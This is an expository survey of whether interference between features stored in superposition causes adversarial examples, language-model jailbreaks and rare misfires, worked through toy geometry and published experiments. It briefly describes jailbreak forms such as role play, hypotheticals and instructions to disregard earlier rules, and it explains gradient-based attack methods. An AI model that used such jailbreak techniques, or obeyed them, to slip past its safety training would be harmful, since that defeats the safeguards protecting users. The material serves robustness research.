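# Interference between overlapping features as a cause of adversarial and rare failures in neural networks

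## Features, superposition and the three kinds of failure

Interference between features is a proposed cause of errors in neural networks. A network appears to represent far more features, or properties of its input, than it has dimensions, so the features must share dimensions. A feature that is present can then make an absent one look faintly present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this sharing, called superposition, in very small networks and found that the networks became easier to fool as the sharing increased. Researchers have since asked whether the same mechanism contributes to three kinds of failure in full-sized networks: classifiers mislabeling images that were altered to mislead them, language models responding to prompts that bypass their safety training, and occasional odd mistakes on inputs that nobody tampered with.

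### Activations, features and directions

Each layer of a neural network receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. These new numbers are the layer's activations, and a list of m activations is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. In many layers, each activation is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also have a residual stream, a shared list of numbers that every layer reads from and writes to.

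A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French or a photograph shows a floppy ear. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition, but Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes any that a network might represent but people don't yet understand. They leaned towards the third, which counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

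The theory also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add that pushing activations along such directions changes a model's output, so the model computes with them. The hypothesis does not cover every feature. Days of the week and months of the year, for instance, seem to lie on circles in some language models, and a circle takes two dimensions.

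Where the hypothesis holds, the activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1, aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the current input, and M is the number of features. Most of the aᵢ are zero on any one input.

### Reading a feature back

Suppose a later layer depends on feature j. The simplest way to recover its strength is to project h onto vⱼ, that is, to take the dot product of the two vectors. Substituting the sum for h gives

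vⱼ·h = aⱼ(vⱼ·vⱼ) + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ) = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summing over every i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation, which is what the later layer needs. The second is interference, to which each other active feature contributes its strength multiplied by its overlap with vⱼ. For vectors of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at a right angle, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the second term is zero and the later layer recovers every feature exactly.

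A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so a layer with m dimensions that stores more than m features must let some of them overlap. This is called superposition. Stevinson and colleagues also require that some decoder can approximately recover the features, because otherwise any set of random directions would qualify. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a wide layer could in principle hold a great many features with only a small overlap between each pair. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) connects superposition to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics for reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries, provided most of the entries are zero.

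The smallest instructive case puts three features in a plane, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, use it too. Place the three unit vectors 120° apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The cosine of 120° is −½, so every pair overlaps by −½. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The readout for feature 1 is correct, but the readouts for features 2 and 3 are negative even though those features are absent. If features can only be present or absent, never negative, then a negative readout can safely count as zero. Networks have a standard part that does this, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. After a ReLU the readouts are 1, 0 and 0, so all three features are recovered exactly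 from two dimensions.

When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is h = (½, √3/2). The readouts for features 1 and 2 are each 1 − ½ = ½, and the readout for feature 3 is −½ − ½ = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. The correct features are therefore recovered, but at half their true strength. If the strengths are unequal, the weaker feature can disappear. With feature 1 at 1 and feature 2 at 0.4, the readout for feature 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the ReLU also sets to zero. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is exactly zero, the same activation as for an input with no features. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

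### Why sparsity makes sharing worthwhile

All the errors in the triangle come from inputs on which two or more features are active together, so how much the errors matter depends on how common such inputs are. A feature is sparse if it is usually absent. Many natural properties are sparse. For example, most patches of a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text have nothing to do with any particular person.

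Shi and colleagues calculate how much error a network avoids by representing two features in one dimension instead of only one. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active with probability p independently of the other. If the network uses the dimension for the first feature and ignores the second, it makes an error whenever the second is active, so the expected squared error is p. Alternatively, it can represent the two features in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, and read each with a ReLU. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p². The network then gets both wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

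These networks need a ReLU to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote the training error of a network without one as the sum of a penalty for leaving features out and a penalty for every overlap between feature directions. Representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers that sum. With a ReLU, negative interference adds no error on inputs that have a single active feature, and as features become sparser, such inputs come to account for most of the training error. In their experiments, networks with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features when the features were dense. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, with the directions forming a regular pentagon.

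Unlike the triangle, the pentagon has some positive overlaps. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, and the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. The layer can remove these false readings by adding a negative constant, called a bias, before the ReLU. A bias of −0.31 brings both to zero, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.69 and erases any feature whose real strength is below 0.31. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, slightly longer vectors compensated for the lower true reading.

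A bias of this kind removes interference from only one active feature at a time. If the pentagon's features are numbered in order and only features 1 and 3 are active, both at full strength, their vectors add up to 0.62 times v₂. After the bias and the ReLU, the outputs for features 1 and 3 are both zero, while the output for feature 2, which is absent, is 0.31. If each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the rest, a non-adjacent pair like this is active with no other features on about one input in a hundred. In a layer with thousands of features, any particular bad combination would be much rarer, but there would be far more such combinations, and many small overlaps could add up in the same direction.

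### Polysemantic neurons and low rank

Superposition is easy to confuse with two other things seen in networks. One is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. Superposition is a natural explanation, since some neurons must respond to more than one feature if a layer has more features than neurons, but there are others. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so there is no interference and each feature can be read back exactly. Mixing can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic neurons in networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights had put several features on one neuron, and training left them there.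 A neuron may even look mixed only because people have no name for the one thing it responds to. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor measure of how much interference a network has.

Low rank can also be mistaken for interference. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so passing through a two-dimensional layer limits the rank to two. With three features in a plane, as before, a network could store the first two at right angles and drop the third, or it could store all three in a triangle. The table of each feature's effect on each readout has rank two in both cases, but the first network has no interference and just fails to represent the third feature. Stevinson and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where two output layers can have the same rank but quite different patterns of interference, and so be open to different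 attacks.

The boundary is less clear when features tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of Wikipedia text. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, which helped. "December" adds to the reading for "Christmas", and this is usually right because the two words often share a passage. In the extreme case where the data vary along no more directions than the layer has dimensions, each feature's interference is proportional to its own strength, and the readout can be exact even without a ReLU. But overlap causes an error when an input departs from the patterns the network learned to rely on, as when a passage contains "December" but has nothing to do with Christmas.

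These calculations all start from known feature directions. In a network trained on real data, the directions are unknown and are usually estimated with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an encoder turns each activation vector into a longer list with few active entries, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. The SAE is trained to keep the reconstruction accurate and the list sparse. Each entry has a direction in the decoder, which is a candidate for a feature. Shi and colleagues stress that these are only candidates, because a good reconstruction does not establish that the original network uses those directions.

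### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and rare misfires

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err, without changing the right answer. For a classifier f and an input x, it is an input x + δ for which f gives a different answer, where the size of the alteration δ stays within a fixed budget ε. Random alterations of that size seldom work, so the attacker needs an optimiser. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how the model's error would respond to a change in each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that raises the error, moves the result back within the budget if needed, and repeats. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 such steps from each of five starting points. In one set of experiments, they limited the change in each pixel value to 2 parts in 255, which people would hardly notice. The standard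 defence, adversarial training, runs an attack like this during training and trains the model to answer correctly on the altered inputs, which takes considerably more computation than ordinary training.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes the typical form as a harmful request wrapped in role play, a hypothetical scenario or an instruction to disregard earlier rules. A jailbreak resembles an adversarial example because rewording the request changes the outcome without changing the intent. But the attacker is not limited to small changes, and can rewrite the whole prompt or add pages of story by hand, without access to the model's internals. Attackers also use programs to search for jailbreaks, so the distinction between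 jailbreaks and adversarial examples is not sharp. Safety training can also fail for reasons unrelated to overlapping directions, for instance because it never covered a certain kind of request.

A rare misfire is a mistake that occurs without an attacker, on an ordinary input that happens to combine features in an unusual way, as when features 1 and 3 of the pentagon occur together and the network registers feature 2. The three failures differ in where the strengths aᵢ in the formula h = Σ aᵢvᵢ come from. PGD can search for combinations that, as Stevinson and colleagues note, natural data never produce. The writer of a jailbreak can reach only combinations that some text will produce, and a misfire can arise only from combinations that occur without anyone searching for them. A network might therefore be highly vulnerable to PGD and still almost never misfire in ordinary use, so evidence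 about one failure does not necessarily apply to the others.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Under this hypothesis, the interference is a substantial cause of adversarial examples, jailbreaks and rare errors on ordinary inputs when an input makes enough of it point in the same direction.

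Proponents of the interference hypothesis disagree about how much it explains, and most of their writing concerns adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue for a strong version, in which an attacker makes small changes to many overlapping features and these add up to a large change in the targeted feature. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much it explains in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve superposition. One of these, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that predict the right answer but that tiny changes to the input can flip.

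The hypothesis depends on four premises, which the following sections test in turn. First, it must be possible for small overlaps to add up to a large error. Second, raising or lowering superposition, with other things equal, must raise or lower the rate of failure. Third, networks trained on real data must store features in superposition, which some researchers doubt. Fourth, the failures of actual classifiers and language models must follow the pattern of the overlaps rather than some other weakness.

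## Why small overlaps can add up to a large error

In a wide layer each overlap between two features can be tiny, so the hypothesis first has to explain how overlaps could ever cause a serious error. For adversarial examples, the explanation rests on four narrower premises:

1. Networks store features in superposition.
2. Training keeps interference small on typical inputs only.
3. By changing the input, an attacker can produce combinations of features that typical inputs lack.
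4. Real attacks succeed by producing such combinations.

Part of premise 1 can be established by counting. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reads 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. Llama 3 8B, a language model, reads scores for more than 128,000 words and word pieces from 4,096 dimensions. In each model, the scores outnumber the dimensions, so the readout directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Counting does not establish what the inner layers hold, so researchers use sparse autoencoders and similar tools to study them.

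Premise 2 follows because training minimises the average error. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, only about one input in 860 has three or more active at once, so even a large error on such inputs barely affects training. More data would not change this. Elhage and colleagues note that a network fitted to unlimited sparse data would still do best by using superposition.

Premise 3 holds in toy networks because their inputs are the feature strengths. In an image classifier, the attacker controls only pixels, and the early layers determine which combinations of features a change in pixels can produce, so the premise could fail there. Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images activate more features than clean ones. This suggests that attackers reach unusual combinations, but not that the combinations cause the errors. Evidence for premise 4 would have to show that the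 changes an attack makes match the pattern of the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues found such a match in toy networks and a looser one in image classifiers.

### The worst case

The pentagon of five features in a plane is small enough to work out exactly. Feature 1 overlaps by 0.309 with features 2 and 5, and by −0.809 with features 3 and 4. If an attacker changes the five feature strengths by δ₁ to δ₅, the readout for feature 1 changes, before any bias or ReLU, by

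δ₁ + 0.309δ₂ − 0.809δ₃ − 0.809δ₄ + 0.309δ₅

How far the readout can move depends on how the change is limited. Suppose first that the whole change, treated as a vector, can have a length of at most e. The readout moves by the dot product of the change with the vector of overlaps (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309), which is largest when the two vectors point the same way. It then equals e times the length of the overlap vector. The squares of the overlaps add up to 2.5, so that length is √2.5 and the readout moves by up to 1.58e.

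Now suppose that the attacker can change each strength by up to e, just as image attacks often limit the change to each pixel. The best attack raises a strength by e where the overlap is positive and lowers it by e where the overlap is negative. This moves the readout by 1 + 2(0.309) + 2(0.809) = 3.24 times e.

Without superposition the overlaps are all zero, so under either budget an attacker can move the readout of feature 1 by at most 1e, and only by changing feature 1 itself, which a correct readout should register. In the pentagon, an attacker who leaves feature 1 unchanged can still move its readout by 1.22e under the first budget and 2.24e under the second.

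The first result generalises to n unit vectors spread evenly in m dimensions, meaning that their squared projections add up to the same total along every direction. That total is n/m, because the vectors' squared lengths add up to n and m perpendicular axes share this sum equally. The total is therefore also n/m along the direction of feature j, so its list of overlaps has length √(n/m), and a change of length e moves its readout by up to e√(n/m).

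With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is only 0.03, but an attacker's change of length e can move a readout by √10 e, or about 3.2e. A random change of the same length would typically move it by 0.03e, a hundredth as much. Suppose an input has 20 features active at strength 1. Their combined interference on an absent feature is typically about 0.13, which a bias of −0.4 would nearly always suppress. The input has length √20, or about 4.5, so an attacker who changes it by a tenth of that length can raise the absent feature's readout by 1.4, leaving a false reading of about 1 after the bias. If the feature directions were perpendicular, the same size of change could raise the readout by 0.45, and only by making the feature slightly present.

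A classifier compares readouts, so its answer depends on the gaps between them. Stevinson and colleagues proved that, in a linear network, the most efficient way to raise the score of class k above that of class j is to change each input feature in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two classes' readout vectors. If feature 1 in the pentagon example is at full strength and the rest are absent, the readouts for features 1 and 2 are 1 and 0.31. A change of length 0.37 makes these readouts equal. It lowers feature 1 to 0.86 and raises feature 2 to 0.14, but the largest changes are to features that belong to neither class, with feature 3 rising to 0.22 and feature 5 falling to −0.22. If the right answer is whichever feature is strongest, it has not changed, because feature 1 is still by far the strongest. With perpendicular directions, an attacker would need a change of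 length 0.71, which brings features 1 and 2 to 0.5 each, the point at which the right answer changes too.

These figures assume that feature strengths can be negative. If they cannot, changing an absent feature with a negative overlap cannot raise a readout. The pentagon's factor for an absent feature then drops from 1.58 to 1.09, because most of its overlap is negative. In the larger example, where roughly half the overlaps would be negative, the factor drops from 3.2 to about 2.3.

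Gorton and Lewis write that an adversary can make the total interference "arbitrarily large", subject to the attack budget. If the budget limits length, the factor grows only with the square root of the number of features per dimension, so a hundred features per dimension would give a factor of ten. A limit on each strength is far looser when there are many features. If all the overlaps in the larger example were the same size, the readout could move by about 300e.

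The error under this second kind of budget depends on how the network arranges its features. Elhage and colleagues found that features in their networks often formed small groups, such as pairs of opposites, with no interference between groups. For a given number of features per dimension, grouping does not change the factor √(n/m). But a feature in an opposite pair has only one other feature to interfere with it, so if each strength can change by at most e, the feature's readout can change by at most 2e, however many features the layer holds.

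### What compressed sensing does and does not guarantee

Compressed sensing can recover sparse signals exactly, which might seem to remove the problem. If at most k of n features are active, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 20 active features out of 10,000, the number needed is about 124 times a constant.

But the most efficient attack is not sparse, because it changes almost every feature by a small amount. One can treat those small changes as noise added to a sparse signal, but exact recovery is guaranteed only without noise. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models fail to combine concepts, explains that recovery becomes sensitive to noise when feature directions are similar. The theory's measure of this similarity is coherence, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, between any two directions.

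Some guarantees cover any noise below a fixed size, including noise that an attacker chose, and keep the recovery error within a fixed multiple of that size. Gorton and Lewis therefore go too far when they say that the guarantees apply only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. But the guarantees that cover attacker-chosen noise are weaker. Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, point out that better guarantees are possible when the noise is random, which can't be assumed for a network under attack.

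The decoder is a more serious obstacle. A compressed-sensing algorithm can do whatever computation it needs, while the toy networks have only one linear step followed by a ReLU. Lu and colleagues add that even where theory proves that a good linear decoder exists, nothing ensures that a network has learned it. They show that if each readout vector is off by at most η, and k features are active with strengths of at most 1, the extra error in any readout is at most ηk multiplied by a number that depends on the active features' directions. That number is 1 if the directions are perpendicular and rises to √k if they coincide. This limit applies to ordinary inputs as well as to attacks.

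### From one layer to the next

Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage from an attack compounds across layers, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere with further features. A bias can prevent this by removing a weak false reading entirely, but a stronger one, such as the pentagon's false reading of feature 2, enters the next layer as if the feature were present.

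Multiplying the worst cases of successive layers would overstate how much an error grows. Ten layers that could each double an error could together enlarge it a thousandfold, but only if the most damaging change to the first layer also led to the most damaging change in every later one. For the error to grow that much relative to the correct signal, the signal would also have to stay the same size. Gorton and Lewis found indirect evidence of compounding in ResNet-18, where PGD attacks increased the number of active features most in the last group of layers.

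### The 2022 toy experiment

Elhage and colleagues were the first to test the link between superposition and adversarial attacks. They used small networks that compress a list of feature strengths and then rebuild it. Each feature was absent with a set probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The researchers trained networks at different levels of sparsity to produce amounts of superposition ranging from none to a great deal.

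In a network without superposition, the weights that connect the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small number. An attacker can use the small weights to change the first output through other inputs as well. The researchers allowed changes with a length of up to a tenth of the average input's length. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but this worked badly on very sparse data because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, where their gradient is also zero. They therefore calculated the best attack on each output directly, as a change proportional to that output's row of weights, and used the most harmful one.

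Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This measure is the sum of the weight matrix's squared entries divided by the number of hidden dimensions. The sum roughly counts the stored features, because a stored feature has a vector of length about 1 and an ignored feature has one of length about 0. The relationship fits the derivation above if most of the damage falls on the output under attack, because the networks' error is a squared error and the square of e√(n/m) is proportional to n/m.

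The experiment has two weaknesses. Changing the sparsity changed the data as well as the superposition, so the networks with more superposition were also tested on different inputs and with a smaller attack budget, because sparser inputs are shorter. The researchers also built the attack from the overlaps, so its success does not show whether a general-purpose attack such as PGD would find them. Later toy experiments address both weaknesses.

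Elhage and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, but they sketched what a "superposition maximalist stance" would predict. Robust models should perform worse, because they would have to give up features, and should be easier to interpret. Attacks should also transfer between models if correlations in the data lead them to arrange their features similarly.

### The linearity explanation

Well before this work, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how small changes can add up, though they did not mention superposition. A linear unit computes the dot product of its weights with its input. If an attacker changes each of d inputs by ε, choosing the sign of each change to match the weight, the output grows by ε × d × the average size of a weight. With the same limit on each pixel, the total effect therefore grows with the number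 of pixels. Their fast gradient sign method attacks a deep network by computing how the error responds to each pixel, then moving every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error, in a single step.

The simplest example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a logistic regression, a single weighted sum with no hidden layer, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. Superposition cannot have caused these errors, because the model had no hidden layer for features to share. This is a problem for any claim that superposition is necessary for adversarial failures.

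Interference involves the same arithmetic as the linearity explanation, with small contributions adding up in a dot product. Superposition also offers an explanation of where some of the small weights come from and which directions they make sensitive. In the linearity explanation, a weight can exist because it helps on typical images, whereas the small entries in (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) are by-products of features sharing dimensions and do nothing useful for that output. Stevinson and colleagues describe their work as a similar refinement, in which linearity makes gradient-based attacks possible and the arrangement of the features determines which attacks succeed.

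If overlaps cause adversarial vulnerability, giving the same features more dimensions should make a network more robust, whereas linearity alone gives no reason to expect this. Stevinson and colleagues trained linear toy classifiers and found that attacks stopped working once there were as many dimensions as classes, so linearity was not sufficient for vulnerability on that task. But the correct rule for the task was to add up the evidence for each class and pick the class with the largest total, which a linear network can compute exactly if nothing overlaps. No such simple rule is available for classifying photographs.

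Other researchers dispute that networks are linear enough for the 2014 explanation to hold. A ReLU network divides input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced these regions along the line from an image to its attacked version. This line crossed many more boundaries than a line in a random direction, which the paper took to falsify the basic assumption of the linearity explanation. That conclusion seems hasty, because a line can cross many boundaries while the network's slope changes little at each, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already described their network's outputs as piecewise linear along the attack direction. The finding is compatible with interference, because an attack that switches on many extra features would also switch many ReLUs on or off.

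### The high-dimensional geometry explanation

A different objection is that attacks may be unavoidable in high-dimensional spaces, however a network works internally. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran a version of PGD that stayed on the starting point's sphere, so the right answer could not change. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

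"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a model errs on an appreciable fraction of a high-dimensional sphere, a typical point on the sphere must be close to an error. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A cap around one pole that covers 1% of the surface therefore extends almost to the equator, so it is close to nearly every point. Errors that cover the same area in any other arrangement are, on average, at least as close. For a model that errs on 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.1.

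This theorem depends only on the error rate, so it applies to errors from any cause, including interference. It limits how far away errors can be once they exist, while interference is a proposed reason why they exist and lie where they do. The two explanations would conflict only if geometry ruled out robust networks altogether, since reducing interference would then be pointless. Geometry does not rule them out on the spheres. A simpler network, which squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up, reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples when it had unlimited training data.

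The same network also provides evidence for premise 2. Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. This is a clear case of training improving typical performance while making the worst case worse, though the result doesn't depend on superposition.

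Networks have even more room to improve on real images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3 from the images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was 6.59 away on average. Geometry therefore does not force networks to be this fragile, and interference is one possible explanation for the difference.

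*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved a stronger result that applies even to perfect classifiers. If a class takes up enough of the space, nearly all of its points lie close to its boundary. The proof assumes that no class is too concentrated in a small part of the space, a condition that the two thin spheres do not meet. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on sets of photographs scaled to several resolutions. The share of the space each class occupied shrank exponentially as resolution rose, so the theorem guarantees nothing about such images.

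Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution, across a range of network designs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the networks themselves cause this. Linearity predicts the trend, because each extra pixel lets an attacker add one more small change to the total. Interference alone does not predict it, because interference depends on how many features share the activation space, not on how many pixels the image has.

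## Experiments that control superposition directly

Nobody can vary superposition in an ordinary image classifier without also changing other things. Researchers come much closer in toy networks, because they choose the features themselves. Making the features sparser tends to make a network store more of them, and narrowing the hidden layer forces the stored features to overlap. Both changes make networks easier to attack, although the amount of superposition matters less than how the features are arranged.

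### Varying sparsity

Gorton and Lewis took the network design from the 2022 experiment and gave it 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 of these networks on data that ranged from every feature being present on every input to each being present on one input in ten. Superposition appeared once features were present less than about 60% of the time. Below about 25%, the networks represented more than two features per dimension, which is more than opposite pairs allow.

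The 2022 attack targeted one output at a time. Gorton and Lewis suspected that this was a poor way to raise the total error across all 100 outputs, the quantity that training minimises. They added a little random noise to each input to avoid the zero gradients that had hampered earlier attempts, then took one step, a tenth as long as the average input, in the direction that raised the total error fastest. They compared each network's vulnerability with that of a network that had no superposition, the one trained on the densest data.

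Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension under both attacks. With the 2022 attack, the correlation was about 0.99. With the gradient attack, the rise was less regular, and vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs.

### Training toy networks to resist attack

If attacks exploit overlaps, training against attacks ought to reduce the overlaps. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly in 2022. The training reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks 80% as long as the input. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones and were less vulnerable. They then compared one robust network with one ordinary network in detail. The average overlap between different features was about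 twice as large in the ordinary network, where attacked inputs activated many overlapping features at once. In the robust network, attacked inputs activated about as few features as clean inputs did.

Features per dimension is a sum of squared vector lengths, so it can fall either because a network stores fewer features or because the vectors get shorter. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the experiment and counted the features whose vectors had shrunk to almost zero length. Adversarial training made the networks drop more features at all four sparsity levels tested, which were between 78% and 90%. Elimadi chose that range because the effect was consistent there, so the result may not hold outside it.

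Elimadi also tested which features the networks drop. A second data set had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong features 30 times larger. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, even where ordinary training removed none. Elimadi equates the weak features with the "non-robust" patterns that Ilyas and colleagues blame for adversarial examples. But the experiment's design nearly guaranteed that the weak features would be removed. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input, which works out to five to eight times the size of a weak feature, so an attacker could completely erase or fake one. We can't tell from this experiment what happens to features closer in size to the attack.

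Adversarial training may not reduce the number of features in every network. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) estimated feature counts with sparse autoencoders and found that the count can rise as robustness improves. According to Shi and colleagues, the count rose on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity.

### Why opposite pairs resist attack

Gorton and Lewis did not explain the dip in vulnerability, but they conjectured that some arrangements are easier to attack than others with the same number of features per dimension. A small calculation supports this conjecture. Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, all biases are zero, and an attacker changes the feature strengths by a small vector of length e.

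In an opposite pair, the two readouts are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Only one can be positive, so the ReLU sets the other to zero, and the attacker can disturb at most one output per dimension. The squared changes in the outputs add up to at most 2e², however many features are active.

The number of features per dimension doesn't alone determine how vulnerable a model is. A triangle stores only 1.5 features per dimension, fewer than pairs, but an attacker can change its outputs more. When features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1. Two outputs are now above zero, and the attacker can raise one while lowering the other by pushing the activation along v₁ − v₂. The squared changes can then add up to 2.25e², more than for pairs.

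Elhage and colleagues found triangles in networks with between one and two features per dimension. In Gorton and Lewis's experiment, features were present on 25% to 60% of inputs in this range, so two features of a triangle would often have been active together. Vulnerability should rise again once the networks pack features more densely than in pairs. A pentagon, with 2.5 features per dimension, allows a total of about 4.5e² even when only one feature is active, because three of its outputs are above zero. The calculation therefore predicts a dip roughly where Gorton and Lewis saw one, though it assumes neater arrangements than trained networks may have.

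Arrangement may also explain a second oddity in their results, that adversarially trained networks were often more robust than ordinary networks with the same number of features per dimension. Elimadi found that each feature that survived adversarial training had overlaps with the others that summed to about −1, and took this as a sign of opposite pairs. But any group of unit vectors that sum to zero gives the same total. In a triangle it is −½ − ½, and in a pentagon it is 2(0.309) − 2(0.809), both of which equal −1. Gorton and Lewis, however, found that robust and ordinary networks trained at the same sparsity had strikingly similar arrangements. Adversarial training may instead make the biases more negative, which would suppress more false readings without changing the number of features per dimension.

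### A task with a known right answer

The networks described so far reconstruct their inputs, so an attack can only make the reconstruction worse. Stevinson and colleagues wanted attacks that produce answers they could be certain were wrong, so they designed a task in which they could recompute the correct answer after changing the input. With photographs, researchers have to assume that a small change doesn't alter the correct answer.

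Each input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one for each class. The numbers in a block are evidence for its class, and each is either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. For example, if three classes have totals of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the correct class is class 1, and it is still class 1 if an attacker changes the totals to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.05. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

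The network has two linear layers:

h = W_e x and z = W_d h

The first layer compresses the input x into m numbers, called the bottleneck, and the second turns these into k class scores. Row w_c of the second layer's weight matrix W_d is the readout direction for class c. After training, the first layer represented the evidence for each class in almost the same direction as that class's readout. The trained networks classified more than 95% of clean inputs correctly even when m was smaller than k, which made the directions overlap.

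Proposition 1 gives the best attack on such a network. To raise the score of a target class t relative to the current class s, an attacker with a fixed budget of length should choose a change δ proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The proof is short. A change δ in the input moves the bottleneck by W_e δ, so it moves the gap between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s)·W_e δ = δ·W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This is the dot product of δ with a fixed vector. For a δ of given length, it is largest when the two point in the same direction.

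The formula holds for any network of this form, with or without superposition. The arrangement of the directions determines which inputs the attack changes. Suppose class 1 has direction (1, 0) and class 2 has direction (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If class 3 lies midway between them, its overlap with w₂ − w₁ is zero, so the best attack does not change the evidence for it. If class 3 instead has direction (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, so the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2. If all the class directions were perpendicular to each other, the best attack would change only the evidence for classes 1 and 2.

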